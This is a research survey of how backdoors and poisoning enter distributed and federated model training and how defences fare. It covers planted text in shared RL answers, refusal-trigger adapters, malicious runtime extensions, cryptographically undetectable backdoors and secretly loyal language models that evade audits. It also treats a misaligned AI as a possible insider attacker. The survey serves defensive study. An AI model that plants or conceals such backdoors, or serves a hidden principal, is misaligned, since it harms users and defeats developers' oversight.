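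It is hard to predict whether SENTINEL would catch that backdoor. In one test, it caught every attacker even though they knew the method and tried to push their signals towards a chosen target while looking normal. But that attack would have ruined the model if unstopped, raising the loss to 7.78. A backdoor that develops slowly and barely affects ordinary examples would give the verifier much less to notice, and the running average would gradually adapt to it.

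SENTINEL needs an honest majority in every stage, which the main experiments ensured by putting the same number of attackers in each. If 128 workers, 32 of them attackers, were instead assigned at random to 16 stages of eight, there would be a more than 80% chance that at least one stage had four or more attackers and so lacked an honest majority. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many randomly placed attackers a run can tolerate. For 16 stages and a 5% risk of failure, the formula doesn't guarantee that a run with eight workers per stage can tolerate any attackers. With 100 workers per stage, the limit is 528 attackers among 1,600 workers, or about a third.

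### Planted text in shared answers

In reinforcement learning, a language model practises on tasks and a program scores its answers. Machines that do this together can exchange the written answers instead of gradients, which saves a lot of communication. Each machine then scores the answers and updates its own copy of the model. A malicious machine can poison the training data by writing some of these answers. An aggregation rule for gradients doesn't help here, because the honest machines compute their gradients correctly from the poisoned text.

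Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied this with GRPO, a widely used training method. For each question, the system collects a group of answers and gives each a reward, typically 1 if the format and final result are correct and 0 otherwise. It then calculates how much better each answer did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

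If two of four answers are correct, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of 1 and the others −1. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes all the text in a correct answer more likely, including any that is unrelated to the solution. If only one of the four answers is correct, its advantage is 1.73, so planted text has more influence when the other answers are wrong.

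Blagoev and colleagues trained four copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one of them controlled by an attacker. They tested four kinds of planted behaviour and two defences, and repeated each experiment five times.

| What the attacker planted | Effect on honest models | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase in the reasoning | In almost 100% of answers within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
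| The claim that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Did not stop it | Effect faded after about 50 rounds |
| Code that loads a library the attacker could own | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The false sum earned a full reward because the final answer was still correct. The library could be the most dangerous of the four, since its owner could add malicious code to it after the model is in use.

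In the token check, each machine runs the incoming answers through its own copy of the model and rejects any answer with a token that was not among the 50 most likely at that point. The check takes little computation, but it works only if all the machines hold the same model. It also accepts the digit 5 after "2 + 2 =", which is wrong but likely enough to pass. The overlong answers pass because the attacker generated many correct answers with the model and chose the longest. If all the machines held the same model, published the random numbers used to generate their answers and could reproduce calculations exactly, they could detect any altered answer by regenerating it.

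The judge is a separate language model that checks each answer for mistakes or malicious content. A judge with 14 billion parameters that reasoned before deciding accepted fewer than 4% of the answers with a planted phrase or false sum, but it also rejected a quarter of the correct, honest solutions. Without reasoning, it accepted 95% of the honest solutions but also 86% of those with the planted phrase. A larger judge was better at recognising honest work but accepted 37% of the answers with the planted phrase. Blagoev and colleagues did not test attackers who write their answers to deceive the judge. For long answers, they suggest a length limit suited to the task.

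How a run distributes questions also affects how vulnerable it is. When each machine chose its own questions and supplied all the answers to them, the attack on sums worked almost as well with a smaller share of malicious machines. When all the machines answered the same questions, planting a phrase failed once the malicious share was very low, because honest answers competed with the poisoned ones. Having several machines answer each question can therefore provide some protection. Blagoev and colleagues also tried keeping the correct answers secret from participants in two attacks, but it did not help in either.

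### Rejecting backdoored adapters

Organisations that fine-tune a model together often leave the original parameters unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of additional parameters. In peer-to-peer training, the nodes then exchange and average only these adapters. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a backdoor can spread through such a network. One attacker among 16 nodes trained its adapter to refuse any request that contained a trigger word. The attack success rate reached 78% in the worst-affected honest node, although that node had never trained on a poisoned example. The rate stayed near normal for the first twelve rounds and then rose sharply, so an early test would have missed the backdoor.

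Their defence, CHORUS, does not remove a backdoor that is already in a model. It tries to recognise a backdoored adapter before a node adds it to the average, without knowing the trigger. The neighbours that receive an adapter give it two tests:

- They show it a few example conversations, including one in which an assistant refuses a harmless request that contains an arbitrary unusual word. They then make another harmless request with the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one, even though the word is not the attacker's trigger. The neighbours compare results and vote.
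- They collect refusals that the adapter produces when none of the examples suggests refusing. They then measure how much more likely each refusal becomes when they include it as an example. This makes a large difference to a clean adapter but little to one that has already memorised the sentence.

The first test alone missed 10% of the attacker's adapters and the second missed 8%, but together they caught all of them in the main experiment. Across two models and two datasets, CHORUS reduced the average attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. It rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. For comparison, Biswas and colleagues adapted an existing detector that looks for unusual numbers in the adapters. It rejected over a third of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's.

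These results are much better than SENTINEL's, but the problem is easier. CHORUS looks specifically for refusals, so a backdoor that makes a model comply with dangerous requests or write insecure code could pass both tests. CHORUS also needs an honest majority among each node's neighbours, and it needs each node to have a complete model that it can prompt, because a single pipeline stage can't answer prompts on its own.

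### What the open runs leave unprotected

Covenant-72B used a scoring system, Gauntlet, to decide which peers' updates to include. A validator applies a peer's update to the model and measures how much the loss falls on a small sample of data. It also checks that the update helps more with the data assigned to that peer than with other data, which makes it harder for a peer to copy someone else's work. Lidin and colleagues also adjust the size of each update relative to the median, so that no peer can dominate the average with a very large update.

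Gauntlet gives peers a reason to do useful work and should catch most attempts to ruin the model. But it would probably miss a backdoor, because the validator's data sample is unlikely to include the trigger. The validator also scores only some of the peers in each round.

The Pluralis runs had fewer protections against hostile participants. A gatekeeper program verified the software package of anyone who wanted to join, and workers shut themselves down after certain faults, such as invalid values in their gradients. Only the company's own machines averaged the parameters within each stage, mainly because contributors' connections were unreliable. The average gave more weight to workers that had processed more examples. A worker with correct software and valid numbers could still hold altered parameters, and the average would include them. Pluralis Research's *Agora*, an undated overview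 of the system, lists defence against disruptive participants as future work that is "not yet implemented".

Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis also developed SENTINEL, but recent changes to the company's system may make it harder to use. They designed it to run on trusted machines that relay every activation from one stage to the next, as machines called trainers did in Pluralis-8B. For Pluralis-13B, the company replaced the central trainers with direct transfers between participants. To use SENTINEL there, Pluralis would have to put trusted machines back between the stages or let participants check one another.

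## What a secretly compromised central authority can do

The defences in the last two sections depend on a central party that nobody checks. A server takes the median, verifiers ban suspicious nodes, and Pluralis let only its own machines average the parameters. An attacker who secretly controls that party runs the defences and so doesn't need to get past them.

### Why a majority of honest workers doesn't help

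The captured server in the first section's example can write 3.5 no matter what the honest workers report. Switching to the median or Krum doesn't help, and neither does adding a thousand honest workers, because the server can ignore the result of any rule. The limits on how many dishonest workers a rule can tolerate hold only if the server applies the rule.

The central authority also produces most of the evidence that an investigator would need. It can exempt a file from the data filters, delete a log entry, or show auditors one checkpoint and release another. An attacker could even leave the training run alone, then fine-tune a backdoor into the finished model in a few hours and release that version. The training records would be accurate, but they would describe a different model from the one released.

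Because poor performance would invite an investigation, secret control is most useful to someone who wants a backdoor or a hidden bias.

### Four ways in

An attacker can get into this position in four ways:

- An outsider breaks into the server and changes the parameters there, or replaces the model file before its release.
- Someone alters a piece of software that the training depends on, and the developer installs it as a routine update.
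- An employee misuses legitimate access, as ByteDance alleged of its intern.
- The developer, or someone who runs the company, plants the hidden behaviour deliberately.

*AI Integrity* (2026) compares the likely attackers and rates states as the most capable, with almost no budget limits. States can break into networks, recruit insiders, compromise suppliers or deceive staff, and they risk only diplomatic consequences and possible sanctions if caught. An insider risks prosecution but already has access and knows the system. The only route the paper lists for terrorists is poisoning public data. It also counts a misaligned AI system as a possible attacker, with the same direct access to the training infrastructure as a human insider.

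The hardest case is an attack from within the developer itself. A secretly loyal model serves an actor called its principal, which could be a hostile state or, as *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out, an executive at the AI company. If the principal is an executive, there is no break-in to detect, and the company's access controls work as their owner intends.

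### Sending different models to different participants

In federated learning, a malicious server can also choose what to send each participant. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* showed in 2021 how a server can use this to defeat secure aggregation, which is supposed to reveal only the sum of the participants' updates.

Suppose five hospitals compute gradients of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and the server should receive only their sum, 5.0. A compromised server can send the real model to the fifth hospital and an altered one to the other four. The altered model produces a gradient of zero whatever the data, for example because its neurons never activate. The sum is then 1.4, which is the fifth hospital's gradient, and the server can try to reconstruct patient records from it. According to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*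 (2025), the attack works with any number of participants and requires only slight changes to the server.

This attack steals data rather than corrupting the model, but a server with the same freedom could send a backdoored model to one hospital and a clean one to everyone else, including the auditors. The survey recommends checking that all participants have received the same model. They could do this with little overhead by comparing hashes, as long as they don't send the hashes through the server. This check can't detect a server that sends the same bad model to everyone. Participants may also not check at all. *No More Guessing* (2026), which studies another attack of this kind, assumes they apply whatever parameters the server sends.

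### Software that strengthens a partner's poison

Machine-learning code usually relies on a runtime, the software that carries out the model's calculations on the hardware. Other companies write extensions for it, for instance to support a particular chip. These extensions often read and change numbers directly in memory, because copying the numbers first would slow the work. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, July 2026) showed what a malicious extension could do with this access.

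Their backdoor attack also needs a partner outside the company, who slips a few poisoned images into public training data. Each image has a trigger and a wrong label, as in ordinary data poisoning, plus a faint noise pattern that the extension can recognise. When the extension detects this pattern, it removes the noise, feeds the image to the model again in many later batches, and enlarges the resulting gradient, keeping it within the ordinary range so that it doesn't stand out. The model then learns from the image as if the training set contained many copies of it.

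The table shows the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with a simple white square as the trigger.

| Poisoned share of the training images | Without the extension | With the extension |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| 5% | 62.2% | 99.1% |
| 0.5% | 0.9% | 98.0% |
| One image | 0.3% | 97.2% |

On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, one image raised the success rate from 0.1% to 92.9%. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than two percentage points.

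Most of the usual checks miss this attack. Data filters look for groups of unusual examples, and a single image doesn't form a group. Two filters found at least 96% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images when these made up 2.5% of the data, but found none when they made up 0.5% or when there was only one poisoned image. Inspecting the trained model can still reveal a crude backdoor, because the extension doesn't disguise it. But the detector Neural Cleanse flagged none of the models when the partner's trigger was a barely visible distortion designed to evade such inspections.

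None of the five malware scanners flagged the extension as malicious either. Rahaman and colleagues point out that public scanning rules don't yet cover this kind of software, so the result shows a gap in the rules and doesn't prove that scanners could never detect the extension. A valid signature on the software package identifies the publisher but doesn't show what the extension does to gradients.

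The attack belongs to two families. The partner is a data poisoner, who can write only to the data. The extension can write to gradients and parameters, so if a company installs it on all its machines, its author has the powers of the central authority. A defender who inspects only the data sees a single image with almost no effect, while one who inspects only the extension won't find the trigger in it. The extension is more dangerous because it can also do damage without a partner. In other experiments, it sabotaged training and changed the labels of a chosen group of examples.

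The backdoor experiments covered only image classifiers, so they don't show that one document could backdoor a large language model. Text consists of separate tokens, and a partner couldn't hide faint noise in it the same way. Rahaman and colleagues also built the attack into ONNX Runtime, which gives extensions unusually broad access to gradients. They describe access in PyTorch, another widely used framework, as more limited.

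### Why inspecting the finished model may fail

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that examining a finished model can fail to reveal that the centre tampered with its training, however clever the examiner is. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor, then secretly charges applicants to learn which unimportant digits to change in their application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves the loan.

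The proofs cover black-box examiners, who can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and white-box examiners, who can also read every parameter. "Undetectable" means that no efficient method can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A method is efficient if its running time stays manageable as the model grows.

The black-box construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker adds a signature check to the model. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the model's normal answer if the signature is valid.

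An examiner has no realistic chance of finding a valid signature by testing, which takes about 2¹²⁸ guesses at a common security level. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also requires this assumption. An examiner who can read the parameters might notice the signature check, but couldn't produce an input that passes it. Even someone who has seen some of the attacker's triggered inputs can't make new ones.

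The white-box constructions hide the backdoor completely, but only in small networks with one hidden layer, whose weights the developer draws at random and never trains. In the main version, which uses random Fourier features, the attacker draws these weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding the secret to any input reverses the model's answer. Telling the two distributions apart would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers use to build encryption meant to resist quantum computers. A second version, for networks with ReLU neurons, a common type, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the task of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few unknown coordinates of random data.

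In both white-box versions, the attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a proof that the program ran correctly does not rule out a backdoor. The customer also has to supply the random numbers, demand proof that they are genuine, or have several parties generate them together. However, anyone who sees both a triggered input and the original can subtract one from the other to obtain the secret behind this kind of backdoor.

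More training doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network, using one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers as before but ordinary training no longer changes it. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a model would, however, notice that it hadn't changed.

### What later work added

Later researchers extended the white-box result to larger models, each time with different restrictions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers any training method, including for language models, if the developer then obfuscates the trained model. Obfuscating a model means rewriting it so that it works as before but nobody can understand its inner workings. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, consider the required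 form of obfuscation far from practical. The backdoor is also undetectable only if honest models are obfuscated too, so a customer could refuse any obfuscated model.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in ordinary image classifiers after training. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was above 93% for all three model designs tested. Across all their tests, accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where zero is no better than guessing. The proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with a clean model with random noise added. Anyone who has the original parameters can see that they have changed, but customers of a dishonest developer usually don't have them.

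Bogdanov and colleagues proved the strongest form of undetectability, in which even an examiner with unlimited computing power can't detect the backdoor, apart from a small margin of error. Their networks can have many layers, but the first must be fixed and random and must compress the input, and the others must not magnify or shrink differences between inputs too much. The backdoor is also less powerful than the loan company's, because the attacker can change any input into a different one that the model treats as almost the same, but can't freely choose the model's answer. They also report a flaw in the 2022 lattice construction: people without the key can efficiently produce misleading inputs at least as effective as the key holder's.

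| Work | Models covered | What the examiner can see | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Outputs only | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random weights | One hidden layer | All parameters and training data | Hard lattice problems or sparse PCA |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Any obfuscated network | All parameters | One-way functions and strong obfuscation |
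| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | All parameters | Sparse PCA |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | All parameters | None |

None of the white-box proofs covers a large language model that a company trained and released in the ordinary way. An inspection might well find a real attacker's backdoor in such a model, especially if the attacker was careless. But a clean result can't rule out a backdoor, and better detectors won't necessarily change that.

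Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a data poisoner can't hide a backdoor this well if it enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor doesn't work. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

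The defender still needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which an unsuspecting developer doesn't have. But the proof shows that hiding a backdoor with cryptography requires control over something other than the labels, such as the parameters or the random numbers. The central authority has that control, while an ordinary data poisoner doesn't.

A user can sometimes make a backdoor harmless without finding it. One method is to run the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and average the answers. This works if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, but an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, developed other methods for tasks whose correct answers have a known mathematical structure. For example, if the correct answer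 is always proportional to the input, a user who wants the answer for 7 can pick a random number such as 35, ask for the answers for 35 and 42 (35 + 7), and subtract the first from the second. The model never receives the 7, so the 7 can't act as a trigger. Nobody knows of such a structure for most of what people ask a language model.

### How auditors did against secret loyalties

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how well auditors can find a secret loyalty just by talking to a model. They made models that secretly favoured one politician in certain situations, and varied how much the auditors knew. The first four rows of the table give results from five kinds of hand-written test, each with 30 tries per model. The last row gives results from an automated auditor that held 20 conversations with each model.

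| What the auditors knew | How often they detected the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also the situation that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| Also the principal, but not the situation | 0–17%, depending on the test and model |
| Both the principal and the situation | 40–70%, but also 70% for one model without the loyalty |

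Zero detections in a single test of thirty tries are compatible with a true detection rate of almost 10%. But the first three rows cover seven models and more than 3,000 tries, with no detections. When the auditors knew the principal, they succeeded in about 3% of tries overall. When they knew everything, they saw loyal behaviour more often, but some models without the loyalty also behaved this way, so the behaviour alone was weak evidence of the loyalty.

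Comparing different possible principals worked better. In one set of tests where the auditors knew the situation, a model appeared loyal to its real principal in 18% of tries and to each of four other people in 4–8%. An auditor could therefore go through a list of suspects, but checking 100 suspects in 50 situations, with 20 conversations each, would take 100,000 conversations.

Lamerton and Roger did not test methods that look inside the model, which they expect might work better. A language model that read the training data did pick out examples that taught the loyalty, but a compromised central authority can choose which data auditors see.

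People who notice that a model favours someone may not be able to tell whether anybody planned it. The LessWrong post *a research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that in July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI, which Musk founded, said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

### Several servers that check one another

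If inspecting the result isn't enough, the central authority can be made harder to compromise. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* proposed ByzSGD, a system that runs the server's work on several machines so that no worker relies on any single one. In the simplest version of this idea, each worker takes the median of the parameters the servers send. If three honest servers each send 2.9 and a compromised one sends 3.5, the worker continues from 2.9.

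ByzSGD can tolerate dishonest servers as long as they make up less than about a third of the total, and the same limit applies to workers. A worker can't tell whether a server that doesn't answer is malicious or just slow. If f of n servers may be dishonest, the worker can safely wait for only n − f answers, and f of those may be false. The honest answers outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f is greater than f, so n must be greater than 3f. Tolerating one dishonest server therefore requires at least four servers, and tolerating two requires at least seven.

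*Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* reports that training with its system took about 32% longer to converge than with ordinary TensorFlow. The throughput overhead, which reflects how much slower the system processes steps, was 24–176% when messages had a known maximum delay and 28–220% when they didn't. The servers and workers also exchange more messages.

El Mhamdi and colleagues reduced communication with a system called LiuBei. At most steps, each worker downloads the model from only one server and compares it with its own estimate of the new model. If the model has moved too far or its gradients change unusually fast, the worker tries another server. The servers also combine their models from time to time. LiuBei still needs more than two-thirds of the servers and more than half of the workers to be honest, and a known maximum delay. The comparison also relies on all workers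 having similar data, because otherwise an honest server's model could differ a lot from a worker's estimate. LiuBei lowered accuracy by about 5% and increased training time by about 24%.

Extra servers help only if the same attack can't compromise them all. If one company runs four servers with the same software and the same administrator, one stolen password or malicious extension can compromise all four. Having separate organisations run the servers would give much better protection, but each organisation would then hold a copy of the model, and few companies would accept that for their most valuable model. The participants also need to check that the file the company releases is the one the servers produced.

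### Training without a server

Peer-to-peer training has no central server to compromise, but malicious peers can still plant a backdoor. In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning*, Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues (2024) simulated networks of 100 and 150 machines that exchanged parts of their models. Up to 30% of the machines trained on images with a trigger and a false label. In most kinds of network, when the malicious machines were placed at random and each message carried only a small part of the model, honest machines gave the attacker's answer for 10–20% of triggered images, 10 to 20 times as often as without an attack.

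As in Gabrielli and Tolomei's tests, well-connected malicious machines did the most damage. In networks where a few machines had most of the connections, giving the attacker those machines instead of random ones raised the attack success rate by an average of 48 percentage points. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by 38 points, which would have made the attack easy to notice. A well-connected machine in such a network has some of the power of a server, but nobody chose it for that role or checks it with special care.

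Even without a server, someone writes the software that all the machines run, and someone usually supplies the starting model. An attacker who controls either the software or the model can reach every participant. Peer-to-peer training is therefore a reasonable choice for groups that can't agree on who should run a server, but a poor way for a single company to protect itself.

### Hardware that proves which code ran

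A trusted execution environment, the kind of hardware Google's keyboard system uses, signs a hash of the program it is running. Each participant compares this hash with the hash of the version they expect before sending anything. If a hacker or employee replaces the aggregation rule, the hash changes and participants can refuse to continue.

*FLAIRS* (Li, Rieger and colleagues, 2023) used a programmable chip inside a trusted execution environment to protect a server that filters out suspicious updates, limits their size and adds noise. The chip combined 50 small image models in 1.5 seconds. The same work took 2.6 seconds without protection, and 766 seconds when several servers used cryptography so that none of them could see the individual models. Computing time therefore need not be a serious obstacle for small models, but we can infer little from this about how much computation it would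 take to protect the training of a large language model.

The participants still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and sometimes another company that sets up the chip's keys. Li and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the hardware. This is a serious gap when the suspected attacker is the developer, who may own the building that houses the server.

A correct hash also doesn't mean that the program is harmless, so someone has to read the code, including every extension, and recognise anything malicious. Rahaman and colleagues note that this kind of check doesn't limit what approved code does once it runs, and suggest restricting what each extension can access and repeating some training steps on a different system. The check must also cover any parameters that the operator loads while the program runs, and the random numbers, since changing those is enough to plant a white-box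 undetectable backdoor.

### Splitting authority among staff

A company can also make sure that no employee can change the model alone. It might require a second person to approve every change to the training code, and give the right to release a model to someone who can't edit it. If 20 employees can change the code and each has a 1% chance of working for an attacker, the chance that at least one of them does is 18%. If every change needs two people, the attacker needs at least two of the 20, and the chance of that is 1.7%.

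These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the employees' risks are independent. They won't be if a state is recruiting several people, or if a hacker can steal two passwords as easily as one. The same problem arises if AI systems write or approve the code, because if one copy of a model has a secret loyalty, other copies probably have it too. The second person also provides protection only if they read and understand the change, and doing so slows down the research.

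The remedies differ in which of the four ways in they block:

| Way in | Several servers | No server | Trusted hardware | Split authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked server | Yes, if fewer than a third are captured | Yes, but peers can attack | Yes, except for physical attacks | Only if the hacker needs a second person |
| Altered software | Only if the servers run different software | No | Only if someone recognises the change | Only if the reviewer recognises it |
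| Insider | Only if the insider can't reach the other servers | Partly | Yes, for unapproved changes | Yes, unless insiders collude |
| The developer | Only if outsiders run most of the servers | Only if outsiders check the software | Only if outsiders check the code and hardware | No |

Splitting authority is probably the best first step for a company that trains its own model, because it needs no new technology and addresses insider attacks, which the other remedies may not stop. Trusted hardware is a useful addition because it can show that nobody has bypassed the approvals. Neither measure protects the public if the developer's own leaders are the attackers. Protecting against them requires people outside the company who can check the code and data or repeat parts of the training.

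## When a defence against one attacker also covers another

A defence that covers more than one of the three attackers leaves the developer with fewer systems to build and maintain. A lying worker can send anything a poisoned worker would, so an aggregation rule that limits the damage from f lying workers works at least as well against f poisoned ones.

The rule gives no such protection when the poison is spread across every worker's data. Suppose an attacker adds false records to the shares of all five workers in the first section's example, and these records lower every gradient by 0.2. The reports then run from 0.4 to 1.2, and the median falls from 1.0 to 0.8. No report stands out, because the false records shift them all in the same direction.

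In 2024, Farhadkhani and colleagues extended the protection to this case by filtering twice. Each worker computes a separate gradient for every record it holds and takes their trimmed mean. The server then takes the trimmed mean of the workers' results. If f of the n workers hold nothing but poison, and b of the m records at each of the others are false, the final error is proportional to

(f/n) × ζ²/μ + (b/m) × σ²/μ

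As before, ζ² is the disagreement between honest workers and μ is the steepness of the error, while σ² measures how much the gradients of single records differ within one worker. No method can do better by more than a constant factor. When workers hold very different data, ζ² is large, so poison concentrated in a few workers does more harm than the same amount spread evenly.

The method would be hard to use on a large language model, because every worker has to process all its records at every step. The formula also covers only attacks that make a model worse overall. For example, the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment would add almost nothing to the error in the formula, yet they were enough to create a working backdoor.

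### Whether false data can do what false gradients do

In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) asked whether data poisoning can achieve what false gradients can. They studied personalised federated learning, in which each user trains a local model and all the local models influence a shared global one. They proved that if a user can steer the global model to a chosen target with false gradients, a suitably chosen data set can bring it as close to that target as the user likes.

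The conversion takes two steps:

1. The false gradients settle on a final value. The attacker works out which local model would pull on the global model with the same force.
2. The attacker makes up examples that fit this local model. The training procedure learns the local model from the examples, and the global model moves to the target.

For example, suppose the global model is the average of all the users' local models. Ten honest users have local models with the value 2.0, and an eleventh user wants the global model to be 3.0. That user needs a local model of 13, because (10 × 2 + 13) / 11 = 3, and can get one by supplying enough records that average 13. If records must lie between 0 and 5, as in the first section, the attacker can't raise the global model above 2.27. The theorem rules out this limit by assuming that a user may want any model and that the system will learn it from enough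 data.

The theorem also requires a constant learning rate, false gradients that converge to a fixed value, and a convex error (roughly, one whose graph is a single bowl). Linear and logistic regression can meet these conditions. Neural networks generally don't, partly because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the network's behaviour, so no amount of data can single out one set of parameters. The theorem applies to a network only if every layer except the last stays fixed during training.

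Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the conversion on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Ten honest users held 60,000 images between them, and one attacker with 2,000 images made the global model classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. Some of the attacker's images had pixel values outside the permitted range. A version with valid pixels also worked but needed many more images. The gradient version of the attack failed when the researchers changed the training formula to limit how much any one user can influence the global model.

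In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tried the conversion on neural networks, where the theorem doesn't apply. At every training step, their attacker computes a harmful gradient from the current model, then adjusts the pixels of some images until training on them produces a gradient as close as possible to the harmful one. An exact match may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network.

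The results depended on how the server used the gradients. With ordinary gradient steps and plain averaging, training broke down in three of four runs when poisoned images made up 1% of each batch. With MultiKrum set to tolerate 10% malicious inputs, 5% poison still reduced accuracy drastically, because the rule accepted the poisoned gradients about nine times out of ten. The attack failed against Adam, a widely used update method that rescales each step. With 1% poison, the best accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 66.3%. With 20%, it fell to 62.1%, and training took more than five times as long to reach its best result. When attackers sent false gradients directly, even 1% reduced the model to random guessing under Adam as well.

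Bouaziz and colleagues showed that poisoned data can sometimes ruin a neural network as thoroughly as false gradients can, but less reliably. Their attacker can see the model and rewrite the poisoned data at every step, which most data poisoners can't do, such as someone who posts text on the web before training starts.

One defence can be enough against both poisoned data and false gradients, even if the two attacks are not equivalent. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved in 2024 that when f workers hold poisoned data, no method can guarantee an error below a floor proportional to (f/n) × ζ²/μ. They also proved that worker momentum with a trimmed mean keeps the error to the same order even when the f workers send false gradients. They concluded that a defence against false gradients is not excessive for a developer who fears only poisoned data.

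However, two bounds of the same order can differ by a large constant factor. For 20 workers and 4 attackers, the formulas give a floor of 0.06 × ζ²/μ and a guarantee, after long training, of 12 × ζ²/μ, almost 200 times as high. A defence designed only for poisoned data could therefore still perform much better in practice without contradicting the theorem.

### Why lying workers can do more harm on unseen data

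Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, found a gap between the two attackers in generalisation, the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. The 2024 comparison concerned how well training fits the honest workers' data.

The analysis uses uniform stability. A training procedure is uniformly stable if replacing one record held by one honest worker and retraining produces a model with nearly the same error as the original on every possible example. Such a procedure can't rely heavily on any single record, so the model's error on new data must on average be close to its error on the training data.

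For workers with poisoned data, they proved that the change in error is at most

2γC²T × ( f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m) )

where γ is the learning rate, C the length of the largest gradient that any record can produce, T the number of steps and m the number of records per worker. The second fraction is there even without an attack. With 20 workers, 4 of them poisoned, and 1,000 records each, it is 1/16,000, while the attackers' fraction is 0.25. For lying workers, the attackers' fraction gives way to a term that can grow like the square root of f/(n − 2f).

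| Misbehaving workers among 20 | Poisoned data: f/(n − f) | Lying workers: √(f/(n − 2f)) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 2.12 |

These figures omit constant factors, so they show how the damage grows rather than how large it is. The gap has been proved only when at least a third of the workers lie, which means at least 7 of 20. With 4 liars, the most damage that Boudou and colleagues could prove possible corresponds to 0.33 instead of 0.58, and they conjecture that the lower figure reflects the true rate. The difference between the two kinds of attacker may therefore be modest when there are few of them. It is largest when they make up nearly half of the workers. With 499 liars among 1,000 workers, the ratio between the two terms is about 16.

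A small example shows where the poisoned workers' term comes from. The proofs use the aggregation rule SMEA, which averages the n − f gradients that agree best with one another. Suppose every record is a number between −1 and 1, a worker's gradient is the average of its records, and three workers report 0, −1 and 0.99. With f = 1, the rule averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99, and gets 0.495. If one of the first worker's ten records changes from 0 to −1, that worker reports −0.1 instead. The closest pair is then −0.1 and −1, and the result is −0.55.

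A single record has reversed the update, and a poisoner can cause this by choosing its data carefully before training starts. But such a change can replace at most f of the n − f gradients in the average, and none of them can be larger than a record allows, so the damage grows like f/(n − f).

Lying workers can exceed both limits. Suppose 8 of 20 workers lie, six honest workers report 1, and the other six report −1. The honest average is 0. If all the liars send 2.06, the twelve reports that agree best are the eight false ones and four of the honest 1s, which average 1.71. No data set could have produced this result, since no record has a gradient above 1. The liars can also watch for the slight change in an honest report when one record changes, and respond by sending an absurdly large number. The rule then discards all eight false reports, so changing that one record moves the result from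 1.71 to almost 0.

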